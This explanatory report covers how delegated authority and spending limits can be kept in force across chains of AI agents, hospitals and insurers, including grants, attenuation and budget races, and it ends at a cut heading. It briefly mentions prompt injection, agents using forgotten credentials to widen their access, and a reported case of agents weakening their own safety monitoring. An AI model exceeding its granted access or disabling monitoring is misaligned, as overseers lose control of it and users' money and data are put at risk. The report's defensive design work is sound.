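# Preserving authority across chains of services, AI agents and organisations

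## Authority, delegation and the components of a chain

Authority preservation is the computer security problem of keeping the limits on a request in force as it passes through several programs, AI agents and organisations, each with its own rights. The person or organisation that starts the request sets the limits, which should still apply when the last one in the chain acts. An AI agent here is a program, built around a language model, that calls other software to carry out a task.

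In an example from *Authorization Propagation in Agent2Agent Systems* (Donno, Mehmood and Kralevska, 2026), a patient lets a software agent claim a reimbursement of at most EUR 120 for a medical bill. The patient's agent sends the request to a hospital's agent, which confirms the treatment and forwards the request to an insurer's agent, which decides on the claim. The authorization fixes the maximum amount, the beneficiary, the insurance coverage, the treatment and the action that the insurer's agent may take. Donno, Mehmood and Kralevska built a test system around this example, using invented health data.

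### Permission, authority and effective access

A principal is a person, organisation, program or agent whose rights and responsibility matter to a decision. The patient, the hospital, the insurer and all three agents are principals. In their 1975 survey, *The Protection of Information in Computer Systems*, Saltzer and Schroeder used the term for whatever entity in a computer system receives authorizations, and called that entity "the unit of accountability".

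A permission is a single access that one system's rules allow. For instance, the hospital's agent might have permission to submit claims through the insurer's interface. Authority is the wider set of actions that another party has granted a principal the right to cause, with limits on amount, time, purpose and further delegation. The patient has granted authority for one claim, for one treatment, up to EUR 120.

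Effective access is everything a component can in fact cause, directly or through other components. Suppose the hospital's agent files claims for thousands of patients under one general account. It may then be able to claim any sum the insurer's system will accept in this patient's case. Because the insurer's system pays when it accepts a claim, the agent's effective access also includes moving the insurer's money, even though the agent has no permission on any bank account.

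Alan Karp, a computer scientist who works on access control, gave a smaller example in Nicol's *Permity* (2026), a mailing-list thread on this vocabulary. Only the administrator and the web server have permission to read the file that holds a home page. Visitors lack this permission, but they can all see the page because the server reads the file and sends them its contents.

Karp would say that the visitor has "authority" to see the file. The literature on object capabilities (an approach in which holding a reference to an object is itself the right to use it) uses "authority" for what this report calls effective access. *Paradigm Regained* (Miller and Shapiro, 2003) distinguishes permissions, which cover what a program may do to objects it can reach directly, from authority, which covers the effects it can cause, including through other programs. In this sense, if Alice may read a file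 and sends copies to Bob, Bob has authority to read it. Other participants in the *Permity* thread found this confusing, because "has authority" sounds as though somebody had approved the access. One of them preferred "ability".

Karp points out that effective access changes when the component at the other end changes its behaviour, even if every permission stays the same. If an insurer raises its threshold for automatic payment, the hospital's agent can cause larger automatic payments, but no access list records the change. A list of permissions still gives an upper bound on effective access. Miller and Shapiro show that one can rule out an effect by checking that no path of permitted interactions leads to it, and that knowing how the programs along the path behave makes the bound tighter.

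Delegation is one principal granting another the right to act for it, within limits. A delegation chain is the ordered sequence of principals through which authority has passed. A scope is the machine-readable statement of which actions, objects and amounts a grant covers. Attenuation means narrowing the grant as it is passed on, so that the recipient gets no more than the giver held. For example, the patient's agent might pass the hospital's agent only the right to confirm the treatment and forward this claim.

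### The property sought

Let *A*ᵢ stand for the authority that component *i* has received from upstream, and *E*ᵢ for its effective access when it acts for the patient. Authority preservation is the property that

*E*ᵢ ⊆ *A*ᵢ for every component *i* in the chain.

The phrase "when it acts for the patient" limits the property to what the hospital's agent can cause in this patient's name, all of which must stay within this patient's grant. The agent may still hold rights beyond the EUR 120, since it has other patients.

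Because a component's effective access depends on the components it acts through, a check at the end of the chain also constrains the components before it. If the insurer's system checks each claim against the patient's own limit of EUR 120 and refuses anything higher, the hospital's agent can request EUR 500 but cannot cause that amount to be paid. An enforcement point is a place where the system makes such a check and can block the action. Without one, a single component with broad rights can break the property for the whole chain.

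An investigator should also be able to trace every action to a principal who can answer for it. *Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* (Surapani, Kakitapelli and colleagues, 2026), a review of 89 sources, calls for each consequential action to be traceable to a human principal, to stay within what that human delegated, and to remain open to challenge afterwards. It finds that few documented deployments reliably achieve all three from end to end.

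A chain might pay exactly EUR 120 without keeping logs, or keep perfect logs and still pay far too much, so neither property guarantees the other. Bucci, Caballero and colleagues, in *Delegated Authority Problem Space Report*, an early draft from the Decentralized Identity Foundation, add that the answerable party can never be the agent, because it may exist for only a few seconds and nobody can punish it. The answerable party has to be whoever set the task, or perhaps the provider of the model or the tools. They would trace responsibility one hop at a time. Alice knows that she delegated to Bob, and Bob knows that he delegated to Carol, but Alice need not know who Carol is. This is convenient between organisations, but it works only if everyone in the chain kept a record and is willing to produce it.

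### Who is calling, and what the call may do

Authentication establishes who an entity is, and authorization determines what it may do. Chains make this distinction easy to lose. Donno and colleagues used Agent2Agent (A2A), a protocol for messages between agents in which each hop is a new request. The insurer's agent can therefore verify that the hospital's agent sent it a request, but this alone does not show that the claim is within what the patient allowed. Donno and colleagues also stress that valid evidence of the patient's approval does not prove who is presenting it now, because somebody may have copied it from an earlier request.

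Systems usually carry such evidence in a token, a piece of data that is signed or protected by a secret and shows what its holder may do. Within an organisation's systems, the authorization server issues tokens and decides what they allow.

A 2026 O'Reilly article, whose author is developing a delegation protocol, raises the separate question of whether a particular action derived legitimately from an upstream instruction. In its example, a payer asks a bookkeeping agent for a payment, and the bookkeeping agent asks a banking agent to make the transfer. Only the banking agent needs banking rights. The bookkeeping agent needs to verify that the request came from an authorized payer, and the banking agent needs to verify that it came from an authorized bookkeeper.

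This keeps dangerous rights in one place. But if each party checks only its immediate neighbour, nobody checks the chain as a whole, and a genuine bookkeeping agent that has misread an invoice will still get its transfer approved. The article therefore also recommends narrowed permissions, a stated purpose and a record of the chain. *Rethinking Access Control for AI Agents* (2026), a survey, likewise distinguishes identity binding, which establishes who acts on whose behalf, from delegation, which limits the authority each agent receives.

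### Acting as someone and acting for someone

A patient might give the agent the password to the insurer's website, and the agent would then act *as* the patient. *RFC 8693* (Jones, Nadalin and colleagues, 2020), the internet standard for exchanging one token for another, calls this impersonation. Within a defined context, the agent has all the patient's rights, and the receiving system cannot tell the two apart. Under delegation, the agent acts *for* the patient but keeps its own identity, and everyone involved understands that it represents someone else.

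A delegation token typically names both the subject, on whose behalf an action is taken, and the actor, who performs it. In the process that *AI Identity* (2026) describes, the agent presents its own credential and the user's original token to the authorization server, which issues a new token with the two identities in separate fields so that a service further down the chain can verify both.

Sources define impersonation differently. *Overlaying Governance* (2026) equates it with full delegation, in which the agent acts for someone without any constraints. The standard also allows impersonation that is limited in scope, in time or to a single use. It seems better to separate how much authority passes to the agent from whether the receiver can see who is exercising it. For example, a token that names only the patient could limit the agent to EUR 120, but the insurer's log would still attribute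 the agent's mistakes to the patient.

Bucci and colleagues count a grant as delegation only if the giver can revoke it separately from their own access and the system can attribute its use to the recipient. Sharing a password meets neither condition. It is like a night club member telling a friend their secret personal entry code. The club cannot tell which of them came in, and the member cannot shut the friend out without changing the code and cancelling their own access too.

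*Back to the Future*, a 2026 article from the US standards agency NIST, reports that handing personal and company credentials to agents has quickly become a common way to give them access. Running an agent locally under the user's own account has the same effect. Attempts to forbid delegation can make the problem worse. Bucci and colleagues argue that people whose systems will not let them delegate share a secret or relay requests themselves, and both workarounds hide who did what.

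Naming both parties makes the chain visible, but *Bounded Agents* (2026) observes that recording a chain does not narrow the authority passed along it. A token can list the patient, the patient's agent and the hospital's agent in the right order and still permit a claim of any size.

### The principals in a chain

Surapani and colleagues arrange the principals in five levels, numbered from zero. Here is that ordering applied to the patient's side of the reimbursement.

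| Level | Principal | Role | In the reimbursement |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | User | Source of the authority | The patient |
| 1 | Operator | Configures the agent, sets policy, supplies credentials | The company that runs the patient's agent |
| 2 | Main agent | Interprets the task, divides it up, selects tools | The patient's agent |
| 3 | Sub-agent | Performs one part of the task | A helper that reads the invoice |
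| 4 | Tool or service | Executes the final operation | The hospital's interface for requests |

The levels rank authority, but an actual chain need not have five links, and delegation can branch, merge or pass between equals. The ordering also does not carry over directly from one organisation to another. From the patient's side, the hospital's agent sits behind a service at level 4, but inside the hospital it is a main agent with its own operator, and the levels start again.

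The operator stands below the user in the chain, but its policy can prohibit what a user asks for, and it may offer tools that a particular user has no right to use. So the operator passes on the user's authority and also adds rules that did not come from the user.

Level 4 also has two roles. An email inbox, for example, is a resource that an agent may or may not have authority to read, and a source of text written by strangers. Surapani and colleagues therefore keep two graphs. One records who holds authority and who passed it to whom, and the other records provenance, meaning where data or an instruction came from and what it influenced. A system should consult both before a tool runs, because the patient's agent may be authorised to submit a claim even though the sentence that prompted this particular claim came from a forged invoice.

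### Two kinds of boundary

A domain is a set of systems under one administration, with its own identities and access rules. The hospital is one domain and the insurer is another. When a request crosses from one to the other, the receiving domain does not recognise the sender's user accounts and job roles by default. The insurer may trust the hospital's platform without learning on which patient's behalf it is acting. *AI Identity* reports that a NIST project and industry guidelines both treat the lack of a standard format for delegation chains as an obstacle to adoption by companies. Policies are even harder to carry across domains than identities. Bucci and colleagues think it impractical to expect a company to understand the rules of another company with which it has no direct relationship, a routine situation with subcontractors.

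A governance layer is a source of binding rules on an action, and several layers can apply to the same action. In the patient's claim, the EUR 120 limit is the patient's rule. The company that runs the patient's agent might also require a confirmation before any claim goes out, the insurer has its terms of coverage, and health-privacy law restricts which records the hospital may send. Governance layers do not match domains one to one, since several layers can apply inside one company and one law can cover every company in the chain. When a grant crosses into another domain, the receiver needs a way to verify it. Where several governance layers apply, another rule may forbid the action even if the grant is genuine.

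### What AI agents change

The problem is much older than AI agents. In 2003 Miller and Shapiro pointed out that a game of Solitaire ran with all of its user's rights, although it needed only to draw in its window and perhaps save a file. It could search the user's email without breaking any of the system's rules. They also compared two Unix commands that can copy a file. `cp` receives two file names as text, so it must run with the right to open any file the user might name. `cat` can do the same job with two files that the user's shell has already opened, so it would need access only to those two. The remedy, long known as least privilege, is to give each program only the permissions its job requires.

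Least privilege presupposes that someone knows what the job requires. In *Agency as a New Organizing Abstraction for Computer Science*, Foster (2026) writes that "a process executes a program; an agent pursues a goal". Conventional automation can run unattended for months, but a developer has specified in advance what it does in each situation. An agent decides what to do at run time, based on its goal and whatever it encounters. Bucci and colleagues give the example of an agent that pays bills the day before they are due. It needs permission to move money, which would also let it put the money into a risky investment. In the NIST draft *Accelerating the Adoption of Software and AI Agent Identity and Authorization*, Booth, Fisher and colleagues (2026) asked for public comments on questions including how to establish least privilege for an agent whose required actions nobody can fully predict.

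Agents also act on text from outside. In an attack known as prompt injection, a line in an invoice or an email can redirect an agent. The agent then becomes a confused deputy, a component that is led to use its own rights for a party that does not have them. An agent can also exceed its intended access without an attacker. NIST warns that agents try several paths towards a goal, and that even a tightly limited agent may come across forgotten credentials and use them to gain more access.

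Agents also delegate further, often to sub-agents that exist only for one task. The permission that takes effect at the last service is often broader, harder to attribute or longer-lived than the authority granted at the start, a problem Surapani and colleagues call authority drift. Ordinary summarising can cause it. For example, the main agent gives a sub-agent a shortened description of the task, and the sub-agent calls a service with a credential that identifies the software it runs on but not the user. The service authenticates the call correctly but cannot connect it to anything the user approved.

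## Turning a person's request into a bounded grant

A patient who wants a bill reimbursed will probably tell their agent something like "sort out my hospital bill", without specifying a maximum amount, a beneficiary or an expiry date. A person or a program then has to turn that sentence into a grant. Later components may narrow the grant but not widen it, so the first grant limits the authority of the whole chain.

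Suppose a patient wants EUR 120 back, but the first grant covers any claim up to EUR 5,000. The hospital's agent claims EUR 500, the insurer's system compares this with the grant, and the payment goes through. Authority is still preserved at every hop, because the claim is within the grant. A careful agent further along could narrow the grant to EUR 120 if it had that figure, but nobody wrote it down. *Rethinking Access Control for AI Agents* notes that cryptography can stop later agents from expanding a grant, but the choice of scope may itself depend on a language model.

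### What a sentence and a scope leave out

"Sort out my hospital bill" could mean paying it, disputing it, asking for instalments or claiming it from the insurer. An agent may interpret such a vague request broadly. According to ABC News' *OpenAI says its AI agents disabled their own monitoring* (2026), OpenAI disclosed in October 2026 that agents had taken routine instructions as permission to weaken its safety monitoring.

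Many web services handle permissions through OAuth, the standard behind the screens that ask whether an application may use somebody's calendar or files. An ordinary OAuth scope is a short fixed label such as `files.read`. It specifies a kind of access and a class of objects, but not a purpose, recipient, amount or end point for the task. This scope is both too broad and too narrow for the patient's claim, because the agent could read every file in the account, including tax returns, but could not submit a claim.

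Sharma, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond OAuth*, describe this as a gap between an operator, such as "transfer", and an operation, such as "transfer $100 to Bob". With an ordinary scope, the bank can check only whether the agent may make transfers, not the amount or recipient. Sharma and colleagues argue that finer scopes, such as one for transfers up to $500, do not solve this because there are too many combinations of amounts, recipients and dates, and some values do not exist when the user consents. For example, "Pay a quarter of my card balance" has no amount until somebody looks up the balance. A general spending cap does not solve it either, since an agent asked to pay $100 has no right to pay $499 just because the cap is $500.

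### Structured requests

Lodderstedt, Richer and Campbell, in *OAuth 2.0 Rich Authorization Requests*, extend OAuth with a structured object that can replace the label. The application, here the patient's agent, includes this object in its request, and the object's type determines which other fields it may contain. Common fields cover the actions, the service's location, the kinds of data and the specific resource. Their payment example adds an amount of EUR 123.50, a named creditor and the creditor's bank account. The authorization server shows the request to the user, who may grant less than the application asked for, and then issues a token tied to the approved details. The authorization server and the service that receives the token enforce those details together.

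The authorization server must refuse a request that contains an unknown field, which prevents limits from being silently dropped. If the patient's agent specifies a maximum amount but the insurer's claim type has no field for it, the agent gets an error instead of a token without the limit. The user can also make a grant more specific while consenting. For example, an application may ask to read a medical record without knowing its number, and the server adds the number once the user has picked the record.

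An object that lists "read" and "write" as actions and "contacts" and "photos" as data permits both actions on both kinds of data, so an application that should only read contacts and write photos has to send two objects.

Each service decides what most of the fields mean, so there is no standard way to tell whether one request is broader than another. This makes it harder to check that an agent has passed on a smaller grant. Applications also have no standard way to discover how a service describes its request types. *OAuth 2.0 RAR Metadata and Error Signaling* (Zehavi, 2026), a draft extension, proposes published descriptions and an error that helps the application correct an insufficient request.

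Sharma and colleagues object that structured requests lead back to asking the user about every call. This seems a little too strong, since one request can hold several objects and a service could define a field for a maximum. Their point about values that nobody knows yet is harder to answer. The format also doesn't prevent misunderstandings, because an agent that has misunderstood the patient can still fill in every field correctly.

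### Permissions drafted from plain language

South, Marro and colleagues (2025), in *Authenticated Delegation and Authorized AI Agents*, propose that a language model draft an agent's access rules and a person review them. In their example, a user allows an agent to work in the directories for "projectAlpha" but not in the financial folders. The model lists the project's resources and adds an explicit denial for a folder called `financials2023`. The user corrects the draft if necessary and approves it. Conventional software then enforces the rules, so an attacker who manipulates the agent still cannot make it open that folder.

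They considered leaving the limits in natural language but concluded that this was too unreliable on its own, because phrases such as "private emails" mean different things in different contexts. They also distinguish task scoping, which limits what an agent may do, from resource scoping, which limits the data, interfaces and tools it may use. They build on resource scoping because software can list resources and check access to them. For the reimbursement, resource rules could confine the agent to one invoice and the insurer's claims interface, but the agent could still claim the wrong amount. To prevent that, the rules would need fields like those in a structured request.

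The user's review is the main safeguard against a bad translation. If the financial data also sits in a folder called "Q3 planning" and the model misses it, the user has to notice that the folder is missing from the draft. South and colleagues leave the reliability of the translation to future work.

### Grants derived from the task

Sharma and colleagues built a system called PAuth, in which the task description itself becomes the grant. The user signs the text, so the agent cannot alter it, and each server involved receives a copy. Each server then does the following:

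1. A language model translates the text into a short program in a restricted language.
2. Ordinary code extracts a "slice", meaning the part of the program that determines the call this server should expect, with a formula for each value and any conditions.
3. The server compares every incoming call with its slice and asks the user about any call that does not match.

Suppose a user tells an agent, "if my Citi card balance is over $1,000, pay a quarter of it from my Chase account". Citi reports a balance of $1,200 and signs it together with a description of its source. Chase verifies the signature, confirms that the balance is over $1,000, calculates a quarter of it and accepts a payment of $300 to Citi. If the agent tries to pay $301, or to send the $300 to someone else, Chase asks the user. The agent cannot forge a different balance because it does not have Citi's signing key.

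The team tested PAuth on 100 tasks and on 634 calls that departed from them by changing a value, using the wrong tool or skipping a condition. When the task descriptions were complete, all 100 tasks ran without prompting the user. With the original wording, 71 did, and the other 29 prompted the user because they left something unspecified. PAuth blocked all 634 off-task calls.

"Blocked" here means that the server asked the user, so the last defence is still a person reading a prompt. The researchers also assume that the task is unambiguous and that the user reviews it carefully. "Sort out my hospital bill" is too ambiguous, so the agent would first have to expand it into a full description for the patient to sign. Every server also sees the whole task text, and a patient may not want their bank to read about their treatment.

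### Signed payment mandates

The Agent Payments Protocol (AP2) applies the signed grant to payments. The shopping agent drafts the terms, and a "trusted surface", an interface that must not rely on a language model, shows them to the user and obtains a signature. According to AP2's *Agent Payments Protocol Documentation*, this produces two linked mandates. The merchant checks the mandate for the goods, and the companies that handle the payment check the other.

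If the user is present, they sign the final purchase. To let the agent buy something later, the user instead signs an "open" mandate with constraints, such as permitted payees, a range of amounts, a total budget, dates and how often the agent may pay. Once the agent finds a suitable purchase, it signs a "closed" mandate with its own key. The merchant and the payment companies must then use deterministic code to check that the purchase meets the constraints. If the merchant is unsure, it can require the user to return and confirm. The documentation recommends the shortest expiry that still lets the agent finish.

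AP2 would only partly fit the reimbursement, because its current specification does not cover delegation from one shopping agent to another. It is also not yet a common standard. The FIDO Alliance (2026), the industry body behind passkeys, announced in April that it would develop payment specifications from Google's AP2 and Mastercard's Verifiable Intent. In the World Economic Forum's *Why trust in AI agents requires open global standards* (2026), published in September, the alliance's head, Andrew Shikiar, still described verifiable, revocable limits as future work. *OAuth Is Asking What Authorization Needs to Become* (Flanagan, 2026) reports that the group that maintains OAuth is re-examining its assumptions as agents act with less human involvement.

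### One grant written out

The patient's grant might look like this as a structured request. The reference numbers and dates are invented, and the insurer would have to define the type and several of the fields.

| Field | Value | What it rules out |
|---|---|---|
| Type | Medical reimbursement claim | Requests with fields the insurer does not recognise |
| Patient | Holder of policy 8841 | Claims on anyone else's policy |
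| Agent | The patient's agent, identified by its key | Use by a program that has copied the grant |
| Purpose | Reimbursement of one hospital bill | Nothing automatically, but it helps a person reviewing the claim |
| Location | The insurer's claims service | Use at any other service |
| Actions | Submit a claim, check its status | Changing the policy or the patient's details |
| Treatment | X-ray of 3 November 2026, invoice H-2291 | Claims for other treatments |
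| Coverage | Outpatient diagnostics | Charging the claim to another part of the policy |
| Maximum amount | EUR 120 | Larger claims |
| Beneficiary | The patient's bank account ending in 4417 | Payment to anyone else |
| Further delegation | The hospital's agent, only to confirm the treatment and forward this claim | Passing the grant to other agents |
| Uses | One accepted claim | A second payment for the same bill |
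| Expiry | 12 December 2026, 18:00 | Later use |

Under this grant, the insurer's system would allow these requests:

- On 9 December, the hospital's agent confirms the treatment and forwards a claim for EUR 112.40 on invoice H-2291, payable to the account ending in 4417.
- On 10 December, the patient's agent asks whether the insurer has accepted the claim.

It would refuse these:

- The hospital's agent forwards a claim for EUR 135 because the hospital has added a fee to the invoice.
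- The hospital's agent forwards a claim for EUR 90 on the right invoice, but payable to the hospital.

The limit of one accepted claim works only if the insurer's system records which claims it has accepted. The patient may also not want the EUR 135 claim refused. If the fee is genuine and the policy covers it, the patient would probably have agreed to the claim, but the agent now has to go back and ask.

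### Refusals, broad grants and fatigue

People are not very good at setting limits in advance. *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (2026) compared participants who wrote a policy beforehand with those who approved actions one at a time. In the initial sample of 94 people, the written policies blocked 25 percentage points less overreach than one-at-a-time approval. The policy group had only 16 people, so the size of the effect is uncertain (the 95% interval runs from about 10 to 40 points).

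Prompts did not stop every overreaching action either. When prompted about such actions, participants who approved actions individually accepted 40% of them, and those with written policies accepted 67%. Each policy also determined which actions led to a prompt, so the higher rate does not show that policies make people careless.

Frequent prompts also burden users. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) examined 290 incident reports and found that user review contributed to 105 of them. In 80 of these, the action was approved automatically, a setting some users switch on to avoid hundreds of prompts per session. In 31, the prompt was uninformative. For example, a request to run `python3 setup.py` looks routine, but approving it allows any command in the script to run.

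*Let the Agent Do It?* (2026), a study of software practitioners, cautions that repeated approvals may reflect fatigue or deadline pressure rather than growing trust. A tool that widened a grant because the user had always clicked "yes" would therefore be risky. The practitioners also saw agents do more than they were asked while staying within their permissions, which suggests that the original permissions were too broad for the task.

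Better information helps people reject unsafe requests. In *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow* (2026), participants approved 55.0% of unsafe requests with a conventional prompt and 24.2% with one designed around the consequences of the action. Approval of legitimate requests also fell, from 91.7% to 85.8%. Most of the improvement came from giving people more facts. When the same facts appeared in a plain chronological log, participants approved 32.5% of unsafe requests, and the difference between this and 24.2% could be chance.

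*Approve What, Exactly?* (2026) tied each approval to the concrete effects of an action. All 97 harmless tasks finished without a wrong refusal, with an average of 0.75 prompts per task. However, the approvers were simulated, and real people may do worse. When language models acted as approvers, they wrongly refused 16% of harmless requests designed to be near misses, or about 2% after the researchers discounted a flaw in the test material.

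### Flexible agents and graded approval

An obvious objection to detailed grants is that they stop an agent from finding steps that nobody listed, which is part of what makes it useful. *Overlaying Governance* describes listing every operation an agent might need as infeasible. It suggests reusing existing rules, so that an employee's assistant inherits the employee's access to documents. This saves work, but without further limits the assistant could read everything the employee can, whatever the task.

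Another approach is to grade approval by risk. *A Two-Dimensional Framework for AI Agent Design Patterns* (2026) describes a system that first blocks forbidden actions, then allows low-risk ones automatically and sends the rest to a person. It classifies actions by how much damage they could do and whether anyone can undo them. *Intelligent AI Delegation* (2026) recommends stricter treatment in areas such as healthcare, where agents would get access only when they need it and only for the current task, with human approval where appropriate.

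The patient's agent could read the invoice, compare it with the policy and draft a claim in any order. It could submit a claim within the grant without asking, but would have to ask about the extra fee. The system would refuse any change of beneficiary. The grant limits the effects of the agent's actions but leaves it most of its freedom over how to do the task.

A system can also seek approval without asking about every action separately. *Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent-Human Interaction Problem* (2026) describes systems that group related actions, ask about a whole plan, or interrupt only when an agent tries to leave a restricted environment. Some let the user edit an action before approving it. Approving a whole plan would work well for "sort out my hospital bill". The agent could work out that a claim is the right way to proceed and propose the grant in the table, which the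 patient could correct once.

Grading depends heavily on the classification, which makes the system block safe actions if it is too coarse and takes work to maintain if it is very fine. In a simulation for *Approve What, Exactly?*, a policy that required prompts only for amounts and new payees still had an attack success rate of 31% per session. Effects that no longer required a prompt accounted for 25 percentage points of that rate, although the figures depend on assumptions about how quickly people tire. The study also warns against skipping a prompt because the agent attributes the request to the user, since a manipulated agent could attribute any request to the user.

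## The rule that authority may only narrow

Once the patient has signed a grant, the patient's agent can pass part of it to the hospital's agent, which can pass part of that to one of its own programs. If every hop follows the attenuation rule, the last program stays within the patient's EUR 120 even though it never deals with the patient.

### The rule and its proof

Let *A*ᵢ = (*P*ᵢ, *O*ᵢ, *b*ᵢ, *t*ᵢ) be the grant that reaches hop *i*. Its parts are the permitted actions, the objects they apply to, the budget and the end time. *A*₀ is the first grant. A child grant lies within its parent, written *A*ᵢ ⊑ *A*ᵢ₋₁, if all four parts do:

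*P*ᵢ ⊆ *P*ᵢ₋₁, *O*ᵢ ⊆ *O*ᵢ₋₁, *b*ᵢ ≤ *b*ᵢ₋₁ and *t*ᵢ ≤ *t*ᵢ₋₁.

These conditions test a proposed grant. To compute one, *Bounded Agents* takes the greatest common part, or "meet", of the giver's scope and what the recipient's role allows. If *R*ᵢ stands for the role, and the same operation also covers budgets and end times, then

*A*ᵢ = *A*ᵢ₋₁ ⊓ *R*ᵢ.

The recipient keeps only the actions and objects that appear in both scopes, the smaller budget and the earlier end time. A scope in *Bounded Agents* also lists combinations of actions that nobody may perform in one session, and the meet keeps every entry from both lists. *A Policy Algebra for Trust-Preserving Agentic AI Execution* (Tripathi, Kumar and colleagues, 2026) applies similar rules when one agent calls another. They may use only the tools permitted to both, and requirements for human approval carry over to the agent that receives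 the call.

Induction shows that no hop exceeds the first grant. *A*₀ lies within itself. If *A*ᵢ₋₁ lies within *A*₀, then so does *A*ᵢ, because *A*ᵢ is the intersection of *A*ᵢ₋₁ and another set and therefore lies within *A*ᵢ₋₁. This holds for a chain of any length.

The argument relies on four assumptions:

1. Scopes are comparable. Any two have a common part, and everyone who reads a scope understands the same actions and objects by it.
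2. A trusted part of the system computes each narrowing. If the language model did this itself, a manipulated agent could write itself a larger grant.
3. Nobody can forge a grant or alter it on the way, usually because it travels in a signed token.
4. The component has no other rights that it could use in the patient's name, and an enforcement point checks every action against the grant.

The first three assumptions give *A*ᵢ ⊑ *A*₀, which concerns grants. Authority preservation concerns effective access, so it also needs the fourth assumption. Without that assumption, every grant in the chain can be correct while the hospital's agent claims EUR 500 through its general account.

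### The reimbursement over three hops

The grant in the previous section let the hospital's agent forward the claim but not pass the grant on. Suppose the patient now lets the agent pass the grant on once, to a billing helper inside the hospital. The roles below are invented.

| | Actions | Invoices | Maximum | End time | Further hops |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| First grant | Confirm treatment, submit claim, check status | H-2291 | EUR 120 | 12 December, 18:00 | 3 |
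| Role of the patient's agent | Confirm treatment, submit claim, check status, read email | All of the patient's | EUR 1,000 | 31 December | |
| **Hop 1: patient's agent** | Confirm treatment, submit claim, check status | H-2291 | EUR 120 | 12 December, 18:00 | 2 |
| Role of the hospital's agent | Confirm treatment, submit claim | All of the hospital's | EUR 5,000 | 11 December, 12:00 | |
| **Hop 2: hospital's agent** | Confirm treatment, submit claim | H-2291 | EUR 120 | 11 December, 12:00 | 1 |
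| Role of the billing helper | Submit claim | All from radiology | EUR 100 | 31 December | |
| **Hop 3: billing helper** | Submit claim | H-2291 | EUR 100 | 11 December, 12:00 | 0 |

The hospital's agent may normally claim up to EUR 5,000, but this does not raise the patient's limit. The helper's role runs until the end of the month, but its grant ends on 11 December because the previous grant in the chain ends then.

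Narrowing can also block a legitimate claim. If the bill comes to EUR 112.40, the helper cannot submit the claim, although the patient has approved that amount. The hospital's agent still has authority for the full EUR 120 and could submit the claim itself.

### Parallel sub-agents and one budget

The induction follows a single chain from the patient to the last program, but agents often split work between several sub-agents. Suppose the patient had allowed several partial claims up to a total of EUR 120, and the hospital's agent authorises two sub-agents to claim EUR 80 each. Each grant passes the test because 80 is less than 120, but together the sub-agents can claim EUR 160.

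*The Agent Operating System (AOS)* (Sharma and Shah, 2026), which proposes an architecture for systems of agents, also limits the total, requiring that the budgets of concurrent children add up to no more than the parent has left. It further requires atomic accounting, in which the system checks the balance and deducts from it in one indivisible step. Otherwise two requests for EUR 80 each could both read a balance of EUR 120 before either deducts its amount, and together overspend it.

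*Token Budgets* (Khan, 2026) collects 63 confirmed cases of agents overrunning their budgets, drawn from public reports about 21 software projects, and links 11 catalogued incidents to this race between parallel sub-agents. The collection does not show how common overruns are, because Khan searched for them. In an experiment, a program with the race overspent in all 30 runs, while three correctly written alternatives, one of them an ordinary counter with a lock, never did. A programmer can forget to add a lock, so Khan also wrote a version in Rust, a programming language whose compiler rejects any program that copies a budget or uses it again after handing it over.

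The hospital's agent could instead split the money beforehand, giving each helper EUR 60. This is safe without a shared counter, but it can leave money unused. If one helper needs EUR 80 and the other EUR 20, the larger claim fails even though the two total only EUR 100. A shared counter avoids this as long as both helpers can reach it. *Fault-Tolerant Budget Conservation in Distributed Multi-Agent Delegation* (Zhu and Wang, 2026) shows that this limitation is unavoidable. If the helpers lose contact, neither can tell how much the other has spent, so both can safely keep spending only if the money was divided in advance.

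Even a correct split can go wrong when a reply gets lost:

1. The first helper submits a claim for its EUR 60, and the insurer's reply never arrives.
2. After a timeout, the hospital's agent assumes that the claim failed and moves the EUR 60 to the second helper.
3. The second helper claims EUR 120.
4. The insurer then pays the first claim after all, for a total of EUR 180.

A longer timeout doesn't help, because the hospital still can't tell a claim that never arrived from one whose reply is delayed. Zhu and Wang therefore keep the money reserved until the receiving gateway reports what it charged, or proves that it did not accept the request and never will. Otherwise, the money stays reserved or the system writes it off. They exhaustively checked small models of the protocol and ran a test version on two processes that they deliberately crashed. Spending stayed within the budget in every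 case they tried, and the checks caught an intentionally broken version that refunded money after a timeout.

Reserving money means some of it will sit unused. The amount reserved must also cover the worst case, which is easy to estimate for a claim of a known size but harder for calls to a language model, whose cost depends on the length of the answer. Khan's default estimate reserved four to six times the actual cost.

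*L3M* (2026) describes a system for running agents that create further agents. The system treats a child agent's budget as a loan from its parent. It refuses any loan larger than the parent's remaining budget, and the loan returns to the parent when the child retires. This guarantee covers one batch of loans at a time, so it does not by itself limit total spending across successive batches.

### Grants from two parents

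A component may also receive grants from two parties, as when the billing helper works for two patients. One grant allows up to EUR 120 on invoice H-2291, and the other allows up to EUR 400 on invoice H-3310. If the helper pools the invoices and keeps the higher limit, it can claim EUR 400 on H-2291, which neither patient approved.

Merging two grants from the same patient can fail as well. If two branches of a task both refer to the same EUR 50, a reviewer who adds them up gets EUR 100. Zhu and Wang allow a merge only under these conditions:

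- Both budgets come from the same first grant.
- They have no money in common.
- One indivisible step uses up the old budgets and creates the new one.
- The new grant's terms are no wider than those of either parent.

The last condition can make a merged budget useless. If one parent allows only confirming the treatment and the other allows only submitting the claim, the merged grant allows neither action. It would be better to keep the two grants separate and use each for its own step. Zhu and Wang point out that a task can depend on the results of two branches without owning either branch's budget, so many apparent merges don't need a merged grant.

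### Scopes in different vocabularies

The hospital files the X-ray under "radiology", and the insurer covers it under "outpatient diagnostics". A program that compares these labels as text finds no overlap and refuses a valid claim. If someone adds a translation table that treats the two as equal, the grant may widen, because outpatient diagnostics probably also includes blood tests.

No general method solves this. *Overlaying Governance* observes that attenuation requires ordering scopes by meaning, and that this ordering remains specific to each field. Sharma and Shah give the example that "read customer case 123" is narrower than "read all support records", but leave the rules of comparison to later, more specialised specifications. *DelegateGuard* (2026), a design for limiting the grants that agents give one another, writes purposes as paths, so `contract.summarize/format` counts as narrower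 than `contract.summarize`. This works well if everyone uses the same tree of purposes, which is plausible inside one company but much less so between a hospital and an insurer.

Quantities need the same care. Zhu and Wang give every budget a fixed unit and forbid exchanging one kind of budget for another unless the conversion is separately authorised, so a limit of EUR 120 cannot become a limit of 120 in another unit. When a system cannot compare two scopes, refusing the request is safest, because a refusal delays the patient but a wrong translation could cost the insurer money. *Bounded Agents* denies any action whose authority is missing or ambiguous.

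### Rights the component already had

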